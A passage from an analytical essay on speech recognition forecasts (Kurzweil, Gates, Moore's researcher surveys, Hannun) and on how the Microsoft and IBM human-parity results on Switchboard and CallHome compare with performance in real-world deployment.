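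In 2009 a cautious reader could have suspected that the networks' gains depended on something peculiar to TIMIT, a small test that many teams had worked on for years. That explanation became much less plausible once different researchers found gains on telephone conversations, and even less plausible after gains on voice search. A forecaster in 2011 therefore had much better grounds than one in 2009 for expecting the method to help in products.

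The absolute accuracy of voice search also depended on factors that had little to do with the networks. Search companies received billions of typed queries a month and could use them to build language models that closely matched what people were likely to ask. Huang, Baker and Reddy write that for most real applications, nothing works better than a huge collection of text from the same domain.

### Two conditions for a forecast

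These cases suggest that a forecast from a narrow test can succeed under either of two conditions. The first is that the product's builders can constrain its use until it resembles the test. AT&T told callers what to say, adapted the system to callers who said more, and kept operators available for the rest. The dictation companies relied on a headset, a training session and a user who wanted to be understood. The test score is then a reasonable estimate of accuracy in use, but not of demand, as the voice dialling services show.

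The second is that the forecast concerns relative improvement. Such a forecast needs a starting error rate from real use and some evidence that the improvement holds on more than one kind of speech.

Automated directory assistance shows why it matters which accuracy figure a forecast starts from. In a trial that Cox and colleagues describe, callers asked for residential numbers from a database of about 25 million listings, which the company could not shorten to suit the recogniser. Accuracy on properly phrased requests was 92% in the laboratory and 75% in the field. The system completed only 45% of the calls that it could in principle have automated, partly because some callers didn't know the first name or the town. If a new method had then removed a quarter of the recognition errors in both settings, a forecaster using the laboratory figure would have expected an error rate of 6%, but the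 rate for callers would have been about 19%.

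## What did people forecast for speech recognition, and what happened?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who founded a speech recognition company in 1982, forecast in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. He added that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his forecast "partially correct". He admitted that people did not create most text by dictation, but pointed out that dictation apps had become very popular on phones in December 2009.

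That grade is generous, because Kurzweil's review doesn't revisit his claim about accuracy, which had also failed. Even in health care, where conditions often suit dictation, the review of studies mentioned earlier found recognisers less accurate than human transcribers. The trend inference failed because error rates did not fall as far as Kurzweil expected. The adoption inference also failed, and might have failed even with better accuracy. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) argued that the way people work was the main reason they kept their keyboards, and asked readers to imagine the noise in an office where everyone talked to a computer.

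Kurzweil's own experience may have made the forecast look safer than it was. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) describes dictating the rest of the book at about 100 words a minute with his company's latest product, though he says he produced fewer finished words because he often changed his mind. In the IBM experiment, correcting errors slowed ordinary users far more. A developer using his own product is also far more patient than most people who write at work.

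### Gates's forecasts

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted the arrival of speech recognition many times. In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, quoted by Elon University, he wrote that computers could already handle a few set commands. Arbitrary sentences were much harder, he said, "but in the next 10 years this too will become possible". This roughly came true. In 1997 people could dictate any sentence to a desktop computer, although machines still made many errors in ordinary conversation in 2005.

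In October 1997, according to Techdirt, Gates predicted that within ten years speech would work well enough to become "a standard part of the interface", alongside the keyboard and mouse. The technology arrived roughly on schedule, and by 2007 Microsoft had built a recogniser into Windows Vista, so his prediction was literally right. But few people used the recogniser, so it was wrong to infer that adoption would follow. In Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about speech recognition again*, an interviewer remarks that people hardly talk about the feature, and Gates replies that millions of users can love a feature that is still obscure in percentage terms.

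Gates made his most precise forecast in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2008, when he predicted "more searches done through speech than through the keyboard five years from now" (Gates, 2008, *College Tour*). According to the transcript, he said that he did not expect the keyboard to go away and that speech would complement it. Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech* incorrectly reported that he expected people to discard their keyboards.

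Even the milder forecast failed. In 2021, eight years after the deadline, speech researchers' median estimate for when people would do most of their phone searches by voice was 2042. Gates had good evidence that the technology worked, because Microsoft's Tellme software was handling the vast majority of US directory assistance requests. But people searching on a phone can type, whereas people calling directory assistance expect to speak. One consultant told Speech Technology that shrinking keypads would lead people to use speech. Touchscreens, which Gates praised in the same talk, probably reduced that incentive.

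Bill Gates kept changing his target dates for speech recognition. *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) relays Matthew Thomas's mocking summary of Gates's claims since 1997, which lists 18 target dates between 2001 and 2015. The summary omits any qualifications Gates made, so it is better evidence that he repeated the forecast than of exactly what he predicted.

Two features of his reasoning help explain the misses. First, he treated computing power as the main obstacle. Gates (1997), in *Remarks by Bill Gates*, told a conference that speech recognition would start to come within reach once processors doubled in power. If processor power doubled every two years, it had doubled about five times by the Carnegie Mellon speech, in which he joked that computer scientists had been wrong about the timing "by a couple of decades or so".

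Gates also expected people to switch to speech once accuracy passed a certain point. In Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, he says that error rates have kept falling but have not yet reached the "magic threshold" at which speech beats the keyboard. The break-even error rate varies by user and setting, so there is no single threshold.

### What speech researchers expected

People who worked on speech recognition were more cautious, but their predicted dates slipped too. Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, surveyed attendees at a leading workshop in the field in 1997 and repeated the survey every six years, sometimes with a colleague. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that respondents received twelve statements about the future and wrote down the year they expected each to come true, or "never". In 1997, 81 of the 180 attendees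 replied, and in 2003, 105 of 222 did.

The 1997 answers were so negative that the workshop participants agreed not to publish them, in case they discouraged funding agencies. One respondent answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that the answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

The table gives median dates from *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023). "Never" means more than half of respondents chose that answer.

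| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation software | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the telephone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Machines match the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for over ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
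| People create most text by speech | – | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

The median wait for the twelve original statements grew from 13 years in 1997 to 19 in 2009, which means the median date moved 18 years later in twelve years. If researchers' expectations had been about right, the date would have stayed roughly the same and the wait would have shortened by six years between surveys. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was "generally no nearer". In the twelve years after 2009, the date moved only two years later.

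The early slippage does not appear in the mean dates. For the same statements, the mean was 2056 in the 1997 survey and 2055 in the 2003 survey, because some respondents gave very distant years. For the statement that nobody would need speech research any more, the latest answers were the year 5001 in the first survey and the year 10,000 in the second.

Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, collected respondents' reasons, many of which concerned adoption. Respondents thought telephone booking by voice was becoming less likely because websites suited the task better. On dictation, one wrote that many users are not skilled at expressing themselves clearly and precisely. In the discussion at the 1997 workshop, many were sure that most PCs would get dictation software. But there was already considerable doubt about how many people would choose to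 use it, and that doubt was better founded than the median forecast date of 2000.

From 2003 the survey also included several of Kurzweil's forecasts, which show how much a forecast's grade can depend on who grades it. Kurzweil had forecast that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009. In his review he admitted that none was on sale in June 2009, but defended the forecast because translation apps had become popular by December. Survey respondents in 2021 still gave a median date of 2034 for telephones that would let two people without a common language talk to each other. Presumably they had in mind better translation than those apps provided.

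The researchers were also too pessimistic about some things. In 2003, 41% thought most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models. That share fell to 29% in 2009 and to zero in 2021. The share of "never" answers to the original statements peaked at 28% in 2009, just as the first neural network gains appeared, and fell to 2% in 2021. The 2% figure comes from only 21 people, and the respondents differed between surveys, so part of the change may reflect who replied.

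### How much training data would a machine need?

Instead of asking for opinions, Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, extrapolated from measurements. He used experiments in which Lori Lamel and colleagues trained recognisers on increasing amounts of broadcast news. The error rate fell by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the training data grew tenfold:

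WER = a − b × log₁₀(hours of training speech)

In one series, the error rate was 26.4% with 8 hours of recordings and 21.0% with 140 hours, a drop of about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take nearly five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours of recordings. The estimate was about 3 million hours from another series in the same set, and 600,000 to 800,000 hours from a second set of experiments.

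Moore then estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. The machine would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. Trained on only as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, it would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech.

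The target in this calculation was an error rate near zero, which is stricter than matching a human listener. In the 10-million-hour series, a target of 4%, roughly the human error rate on telephone conversations, would cut the requirement to about 1.1 million hours. The choice of data points matters even more. In the series with human-made transcripts, the error rate was 33.3% after one hour of training, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123. A line through the first two points reaches zero at about 10,000 hours, while a line through the last two reaches it at about 800,000. The gains were already shrinking, so a forecaster had little reason to expect the error rate to follow either line to zero.

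Even so, later systems used an amount of data within Moore's range. The University of Zurich reports that OpenAI trained the standard version of Whisper on more than 75 years of speech (about 660,000 hours), and a version that outperformed human listeners in the university's tests on more than 500 years (about 4.4 million hours). Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* finds that recognisers trained on millions of hours of speech perform somewhere between a normal listener and a mildly impaired one.

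The agreement is partly luck. These recognisers use neural networks, which Moore's lines did not describe, and their training data covers far more than broadcast news. They also still make errors, as Whisper's results on family telephone calls show. Moore was right to call for better methods and to say that machines would need far more speech than people do, but he apparently did not expect anyone to collect millions of hours of it.

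### Reading a plateau as the end

Robert Fortner made the opposite mistake to Kurzweil and Gates. In his blog essay *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) declared that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. Accuracy on conversation had stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon checked again in 2006 and found no change. According to Fortner, more data and faster computers no longer helped, DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and the current approach had reached a dead end.

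Fortner also offered an explanation, similar to Pierce's argument of 1969. A recogniser chooses the most likely words, so it tends to replace a rare word that carries a sentence's meaning with a common one that sounds similar. Avoiding this would require understanding, which Fortner thought computers were nowhere near acquiring. He cited software for analysing grammar, which he said was also stuck at about 80%, and MindNet, a Microsoft project to extract word meanings from dictionaries, which the company had shelved in 2005.

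People in the field objected within days. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared Fortner's conclusion to pronouncing aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly people to the moon. According to a reader's comment on EconLog (2010), the most popular reply on Reddit was from Jeff Foley, who argued that progress was continuing. A reader commenting on Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* quoted language researchers who put the accuracy of the best grammar software at 88% to 95%.

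Fortner's evidence for a plateau was also weak. By his own account, the National Institute of Standards and Technology last tested conversational speech in 2002, so the official curve could not have shown any later improvement. The 2006 check was better evidence, but it applied only to the methods of the time.

New methods arrived almost at once, and by 2011 neural networks were reducing errors on Switchboard. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) shows that error rates on Switchboard and LibriSpeech fell substantially in the decade after Fortner wrote. More data was coming too. Scientific American reported that Nuance, which offered a free iPhone dictation app, was storing millions of speech samples from its users and testing recognition methods on them.

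Here, extrapolating from the trend led to a forecast that was too pessimistic. Fortner reasonably said that the existing methods were reaching their limits, and Moore had seen the same diminishing returns in 2003. But Moore concluded that the field needed a different approach, while Fortner concluded that no workable approach was coming. In May 2010, nobody could tell from the published scores which of them was right, and the neural network gains on TIMIT were only a hint that a different approach might work.

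### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

In August 2021, research scientist Awni Hannun forecast the state of speech recognition in 2030. He repeated a common saying that technology forecasts are too optimistic about the short term and too pessimistic about the long term. Moore's surveys contain an example of each. The forecast date for dictation software on most new PCs slipped from 2000 to 2020, while the date for a machine that could pass as human on the telephone moved earlier, from 2050 to 2030.

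Most of Hannun's forecasts are specific enough to check, although several need a definition of "common" or "most". The verdicts below are provisional because the deadline is more than three years away.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognisers routinely learn first from recordings without transcripts | On course |
| Most speech recognition runs on or near the user's device | Unresolved |
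| Training on the user's own device is much more common | Unresolved |
| Researchers no longer publish papers that mainly report a lower word error rate on a standard test | Partly borne out |
| Recognisers give other software more than a single transcript | Happening in a different form |
| Models adapted to individual users are commonplace | Unresolved |
| Machines do 99% of transcription, and people check it and handle hard cases | Plausible, but depends on what counts |
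| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | Wrong |
| People do not control augmented reality glasses by voice | Wrong if a few users are enough |

The unresolved forecasts concern how companies run their products, so settling them would require usage figures from those companies. Hannun had good reasons to expect personalisation. In one experiment he cites, giving a recogniser the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4% to 73.5%. In another, adapting models to people with speech disorders cut error rates by 64%.

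Hannun argued that the standard tests of word error rate had saturated and that further gains on them no longer meant much in practice. That view fits work from 2025 and 2026 on medical terms and on errors that change a patient's meaning. But researchers still use the old tests. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), for example, reports scores on LibriSpeech.

Whether the 99% forecast came true depends on which transcription is counted. If every automatically captioned video and meeting is included, machines probably do nearly all transcription by volume. The share is likely to be much lower in courts, where mistakes do more harm. The researchers surveyed in 2021 did not expect automatic transcription of public proceedings until 2030.

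Hannun expected recognisers to pass on several possible transcripts with a probability for each, so that an assistant could choose among them. Some newer systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, take in sound directly and can reply in speech without producing a transcript first.

The glasses forecast is hard to judge for the same reason as Kurzweil's forecast about translating telephones. Meta has sold glasses with a built-in display and voice commands since 2025, but most people do not wear them.

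Hannun was most clearly wrong about voice assistants. He argued that speech recognition no longer limited them and that the remaining obstacle was language understanding, including keeping up a conversation, using context from several turns earlier and answering questions on a wide range of subjects. He expected only gradual progress on these by 2030. He was right about the obstacle, but large language models, which came from a different field, led to assistants that could do all three within about three years of his forecast.

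## Did machines match human transcribers in 2016 and 2017?

In October 2016, six years after Fortner declared speech recognition dead, Microsoft announced a system that recognised "the words in a conversation as well as a person does". Few people in the field had expected this so soon. In Moore's 2015 survey, the median forecast for when machines would match the average human transcriber was 2030. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, said that even five years earlier he would not have thought it possible.

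Microsoft's system matched some human transcribers on some kinds of conversation. On calls between strangers, it made about as many errors as professionals doing routine work, and a 2017 version tied with the best transcriber in a more careful group. On calls between friends and relatives, the careful transcribers still made far fewer errors than the machines.

### The forty telephone calls

The test comes from an evaluation that NIST ran in 2000. It contains 20 conversations from Switchboard and 20 from CallHome, totaling about 3.7 hours of speech and 43,000 words. The Switchboard conversations are between strangers who were assigned a topic, while the CallHome speakers are friends and relatives who talked more casually about whatever they liked and made more references that an outsider can't follow. *Deep Speech* (2014) notes that some researchers called the Switchboard part "easy" and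 the CallHome part "hard", and often reported new results on the easy part alone.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates on Switchboard conversations of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. It compares them with a human error rate of about 4%, which Lippmann published in 1997. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found that Lippmann's only source for this figure was a "personal communication", so for almost twenty years researchers had been comparing machines with a number that nobody could check.

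### Two measurements of human error

Microsoft already paid a commercial vendor to transcribe recordings every week. One person wrote each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. One week, the researchers added the test calls to the usual work without comment. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the machine, each with only one side of the conversation, so they often couldn't tell what the speaker was replying to.

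The transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the machine had rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard was about 20 words in 21,000, and neither difference was significant in standard statistical tests. The machine had therefore matched these transcribers, but not clearly beaten them. It needed several neural networks working together to do so, since the individual models had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard.

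IBM, which was competing for the same record, thought a 5.9% error rate looked high for people. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata et al., 2017) describes a second measurement, made with the transcription company Appen. This time the transcribers knew about the experiment. Appen chose them for their past work and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed all the calls independently, and a fourth checked each transcript. The transcribers could hear the whole conversation. IBM used the lowest transcriber error rate as its human baseline.

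| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's routine transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |
| IBM's machine, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

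On Switchboard, whether a machine matched people could depend on which transcriber it was compared with. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 5.5%, slightly better than one of the three transcribers whose work was checked (5.6%) and worse than the other two (5.1% and 5.2%). On CallHome, Microsoft's 2016 system made slightly fewer errors than the routine transcribers but 62% more than IBM's best transcriber. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

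Choosing the best of three transcribers by their scores on the test favours the humans a little. After checking, the three averaged word error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Using the average instead would make little difference to the comparison on CallHome, where even the weakest unchecked transcript was more accurate than either company's machine.

Much of the gap between the two human baselines on CallHome came from small words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) suggests that hearing entire conversations also helped IBM's transcribers get used to unfamiliar words and ways of speaking.

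The two baselines are useful for different purposes. A company deciding whether to replace the transcripts it buys should compare the machine with routine commercial work, which is what Microsoft measured. Testing whether machines can recognize speech as well as people can requires something closer to IBM's baseline. Even that is not the limit of human ability, because more transcribers could take part and discuss the passages they disagreed on, as Stolcke and Droppo point out.

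In August 2017, Microsoft accepted IBM's figure for the human error rate on Switchboard and announced that its new system had equalled it. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, explain that the new system used the earlier part of a conversation to help predict the next words. Microsoft's 2016 system and the people it was compared with did not have that context. The report gives no CallHome result and leaves that evaluation to future work.

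The CallHome gap took another four years to close, so anyone who took "distant dream" to mean decades would have been too pessimistic. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported a word error rate of 6.8%, the same as IBM's best transcriber in 2017.

### Familiar speakers and a much-used test

Of the 40 people in the Switchboard part, 36 also appear in the standard training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues argued that this overlap made the scores deceptively good because their system memorised speech patterns from training very well. They considered its average error rate of around 8% across six sets of telephone calls more realistic than 5.5%.

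Stolcke and Droppo checked whether Microsoft's 2016 system had benefited from training on some of the voices in the test. Its average error rate was 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, showed a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. Still, four speakers are too few to rule out some advantage from familiar voices.

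The training data also suited Switchboard better. IBM trained its 2017 system on 1,975 hours of calls, of which only 15 hours came from CallHome. The best transcriber's error rate was a third higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the system's was 87% higher. CallHome is harder for both people and machines, but the system had also been trained on very little conversation of that kind.

By 2016, researchers had been testing systems on the same 40 calls for 16 years, so the field's methods may have become fitted to those calls. Tuning a system directly on the test calls would be a more serious problem, but it does not explain Microsoft's 2016 result, because the company tuned that system on calls from a 2002 evaluation.

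Tüske and colleagues tuned some settings of their 2021 system on the 2000 test, the most heavily used one. They listed this, the shared speakers and a possible overestimate of human error as reasons why the system's 4.3% error rate on Switchboard was 0.8 points lower than the human rate. On similar calls from the 2002 and 2004 evaluations, the same system did slightly worse than human transcribers, with error rates of 6.3% and 5.2% compared with their 6.0% and 4.7%.

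### Errors in the reference transcripts

People also wrote the reference transcripts, and people disagree about what they hear on the telephone. On calls from a 2003 evaluation, transcribers differed from one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. Some of these disagreements may have no correct answer, because speakers swallow words or refer to things that only the two of them know about. Agreed rules for such cases can make transcripts more consistent without improving anyone's understanding of the calls.

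Mistakes in the reference put a floor under the measured error rate. When errors are rare and the recogniser does not happen to make the same mistakes as the reference,

measured error rate ≈ recogniser's own error rate + error rate of the reference

If 2% of the words in the reference transcript were wrong, a perfect recogniser would have an error rate of about 2%. Once systems get close to that rate, a further drop may mean only that a system has learned the habits of the people who wrote the reference.

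In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist audit the Switchboard reference transcripts to find out how much of the remaining error was real. They then rescored the output of IBM's 2021 system. Its error rate was 4.6% with the original files. It fell to 4.4% with newer rules for matching spellings, then to 2.7% with the corrected transcripts. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because a script had changed every "I'm" in the reference to "I am", regardless of what the speaker said. Further changes, such as no longer counting "uh" and "uh-huh", lowered the rate to 2.3%.

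About half of the system's apparent errors came from the reference transcripts and the scoring. Tüske and colleagues had described their result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". It was near the limit of what the original files could measure, but the corrected files left room for further improvement.

Faria and colleagues also paid two commercial human services for new transcripts. Under the corrected scoring, the services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice the machine's. Skipped small words explain only part of this gap, because the machine also got 98.1% of the words it wrote down right, compared with about 97.4% for the two services. The machine had the advantage of receiving the recordings already cut into utterances, which lowered the error rate of Amazon's recogniser from 5.0% to 4.3%. It had also trained on most of the speakers. Still, by 2022 there was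 good evidence that a research system could transcribe these calls better than ordinary commercial transcribers.

Scoring also affects the 2016 result. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts and could not reproduce the published error rates. They got 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. They suspected that the rates changed because each team cleaned up the text differently. The absolute error rates are therefore much less certain than their decimal places suggest, although the machine again did at least as well as the routine transcribers.

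### Did they make the same mistakes?

Transcripts with equal error rates can still differ in usefulness, so the kinds of errors matter too. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's 2016 system and its human transcribers made surprisingly similar errors. Both most often made mistakes on short words such as "I", "it" and "and". Speakers who were hard for the system were usually hard for the humans too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

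In another test, visitors to a speech conference read pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by a machine, and guessed which was the person's. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. The visitors saw the correct text but could not hear the recordings, so the test shows only that the errors were hard to tell apart in writing.

The one clear exception was that the machine wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh" 74 times over the whole test, while the human transcribers did so 9 times. The two sounds have nearly opposite functions, since people say "uh" to show that they want to continue and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. The mistake adds only about 0.2 points to the error rate. It may have come from inconsistent labels in the training transcripts, most of which people had produced quickly.

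Mansfield and colleagues found larger differences by sorting errors by type of word. People more often left words out, while the machine more often wrote wrong ones. On CallHome, the machine misrecognised content words, such as nouns and verbs, 80% more often than people did. A wrong noun makes it harder to tell what a call was about than a missing "and" does. Stolcke and Droppo had compared lists of the ten most common errors, which very common words will dominate whoever makes the transcript.

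Awni Hannun also warned against comparing people and machines by word error rate alone. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), he wrote that, in his experience, human transcribers made fewer and less drastic errors of meaning than speech recognisers did.

His main complaint was that the claims were too broad. He compared them to saying that a self-driving car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town, on a sunny day, without traffic. The Switchboard speakers were native English speakers, mostly American, recorded with little background noise and a separate channel for each person. The test therefore left out strong accents, noisy cars and people talking over one another into a single microphone. Recognisers from those years did much worse on such recordings.

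Hannun also argued that companies could not deploy the recent gains, because combining several models multiplied the computation for a small improvement and the best networks could not start transcribing until the speaker had finished. This objection weakened fairly quickly. By 2021, Tüske and colleagues could run their combination of four models faster than real time on a single graphics processor, and Faria and colleagues cite another system from that year that reached a 5.0% error rate while transcribing with little delay. Still, faster systems and lower Switchboard scores could not resolve the objections about accents, noise and overlapping speech, because the test left those out.

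### What the researchers and companies claimed

Defenders of the 2016 result say the researchers claimed parity only on a defined test. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, points out that Microsoft's speech group acknowledged in presentations that parity on one benchmark was not parity everywhere. The 2016 paper partly supports this defence. Its abstract names the test, gives separate results for each part of it and states whom the machine was compared with. In a December 2016 talk, Geoffrey Zweig, who co-wrote the paper, limited the claim to "this sort of data".

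But the researchers themselves contributed to the broader reading. The paper's title, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, contains no such limit, and the original abstract, quoted in BigDataWire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016), described the result as the first report of human parity "for conversational speech".

Microsoft's publicity went further. Its October announcement opened with the comparison to "a person" and quoted its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, calling the result "an historic achievement". It mentioned Switchboard but not CallHome, and discussed noise, accents and groups of speakers only near the end. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) opened with the claim that robots were now as good as humans at transcribing speech. That was a simplification, but it was close to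 the first sentence of Microsoft's announcement.

IBM (2017) was more cautious. It put human parity at 5.1% and said that nobody had reached it yet, but its announcement left out CallHome, where IBM's own researchers had found the much larger gap. In its August 2017 announcement, Microsoft explicitly tied its 5.1% result to Switchboard and listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech as unsolved problems.

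The 2016 paper appeared in a journal in September 2017 under a new title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. The error rates were the same, but the abstract now described the human baseline as "commercial bulk transcription". It concluded that machines were "approximating human parity" when they had enough training data that matched the test. The announcement a year earlier had not included that condition.

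## How much accuracy was lost outside the tests, and why?

In March 2005, a speech system from Carnegie Mellon University began answering night-time calls about bus times in Pittsburgh. Under controlled conditions, its recogniser had got 17% of words wrong for native English speakers and 43% for non-native speakers. When the public called, it got 68% wrong.

Researchers who tested speech recognisers on different speech or speakers between 2005 and 2020 generally found higher error rates. The increases ranged from about a seventh to more than tenfold. Those recognisers are long out of date, so the figures are no guide to current products, but the causes are more likely to apply to other tests. One cause was strict scoring, which made some of the gaps look larger than they were.

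### The Pittsburgh bus line

In *Let's Go Public!*, Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005) transcribed just over 600 calls from the first three weeks of their service, Let's Go. Some people called from the street, or from rooms with a loud television or a crying baby. Others spoke to somebody next to them, and the recogniser processed that too. Leaving out this speech lowered the error rate only to 60%. The researchers judged that about 44% of callers got what they needed.

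The comparison with controlled conditions is imperfect because the team redesigned the system before the launch to ask for one piece of information at a time. The team had no recordings of people using the new version, so it trained the language model on artificial sentences built from templates. Some of the extra errors may have come from that model and not from the callers. *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) reports that retraining the acoustic model on transcribed real calls brought only a marginal improvement.

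A 2010 trial, described in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011), made a fairer comparison because the same systems took calls from both researchers and the public. Speech researchers around the world first telephoned each of four systems, usually from quieter surroundings than the public, and asked for journeys shown on a web page. Three of the systems then took calls from the public. The researchers made 75 to 91 calls to each of these three, and the public made several hundred.

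| System | WER, researchers | WER, public | Calls completed, researchers | Calls completed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 43.8% | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 42.5% | 89% | 65% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 35.7% | 75% | 72% |

All three made more errors with the public. System 3 was clearly the best with researchers but fell behind System 4 with real callers, so anyone relying on the first trial would have chosen the wrong system. The small drops in completed calls for Systems 1 and 4 could be due to chance. Black and colleagues suggest that System 4 coped better because it kept tighter control of the conversation and asked for one item at a time. How the researchers spoke may have depended less on how a system phrased its questions.

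Improvements can also fail to carry over from the laboratory to public use. Williams (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, tested a method that tracks many possible answers and their probabilities, instead of only the recogniser's best guess. In laboratory studies, the method had made systems more robust to recognition errors. On a public phone line for bus information, it raised accuracy for two of the four kinds of information that callers gave and lowered it for the other two. Forecasters can't assume that every method will bring gains on one kind of speech after another, as deep neural networks did.

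### A test that leaves out the hard cases

A gap can appear even if a recogniser performs exactly as well in use as it did in the test. Overall error is a weighted average:

overall WER = sum over all conditions of (share of words × WER in that condition)

Suppose, using invented figures, that half the words in real use come from speech in quiet settings and the rest from noisy or overlapping speech.

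| Condition | Share of words | WER | Contribution to overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Noisy | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Overlapping | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
| All | 100% | – | 15% |

A test containing only quiet speech would correctly measure a 5% error rate, while users would get 15%. Overlapping speech causes more than half of the errors, though it makes up only a fifth of the words.

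Progress on the quiet test would also be a poor guide to progress in use. If a new method halved the errors on quiet speech but left errors on other speech unchanged, the test error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, but the overall error rate would fall only from 15% to 13.75%. Someone who expected errors in use to halve too would have forecast 7.5%.

The CHiME-5 recordings show how much one condition missing from a test can matter. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each one, four friends cooked, ate and then sat talking, for at least two hours in all. Six recording devices stood around the home, and everyone also wore small microphones in their ears, so there are near and distant recordings of the same words.

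The organisers' best recogniser had an error rate of 47.9% with the worn microphones and 81.3% with a distant device. The speakers, words and reference transcripts were the same, so the 33-point difference came from how the microphones picked up the sound. Casual conversation was hard to recognise even at close range. People also talked over one another in about 40% of the audio in this part of the collection, according to *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019).

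The best competing team reached an error rate of 46.6% on the final test recordings, but human annotators had marked when each utterance began and ended and who was speaking. A product would not have those marks. The CHiME-6 contest reused the recordings, and *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the error rate rose from 61.2% with the marks to 77.9% without them, using the same method of cleaning up the sound. The higher figure also counts words that the system credited to the wrong person, so not all of the increase comes from misheard speech. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* reports that, by a similar measure, the best systems in the 2023 and 2024 contests still had error rates above 30% on recordings of these parties.

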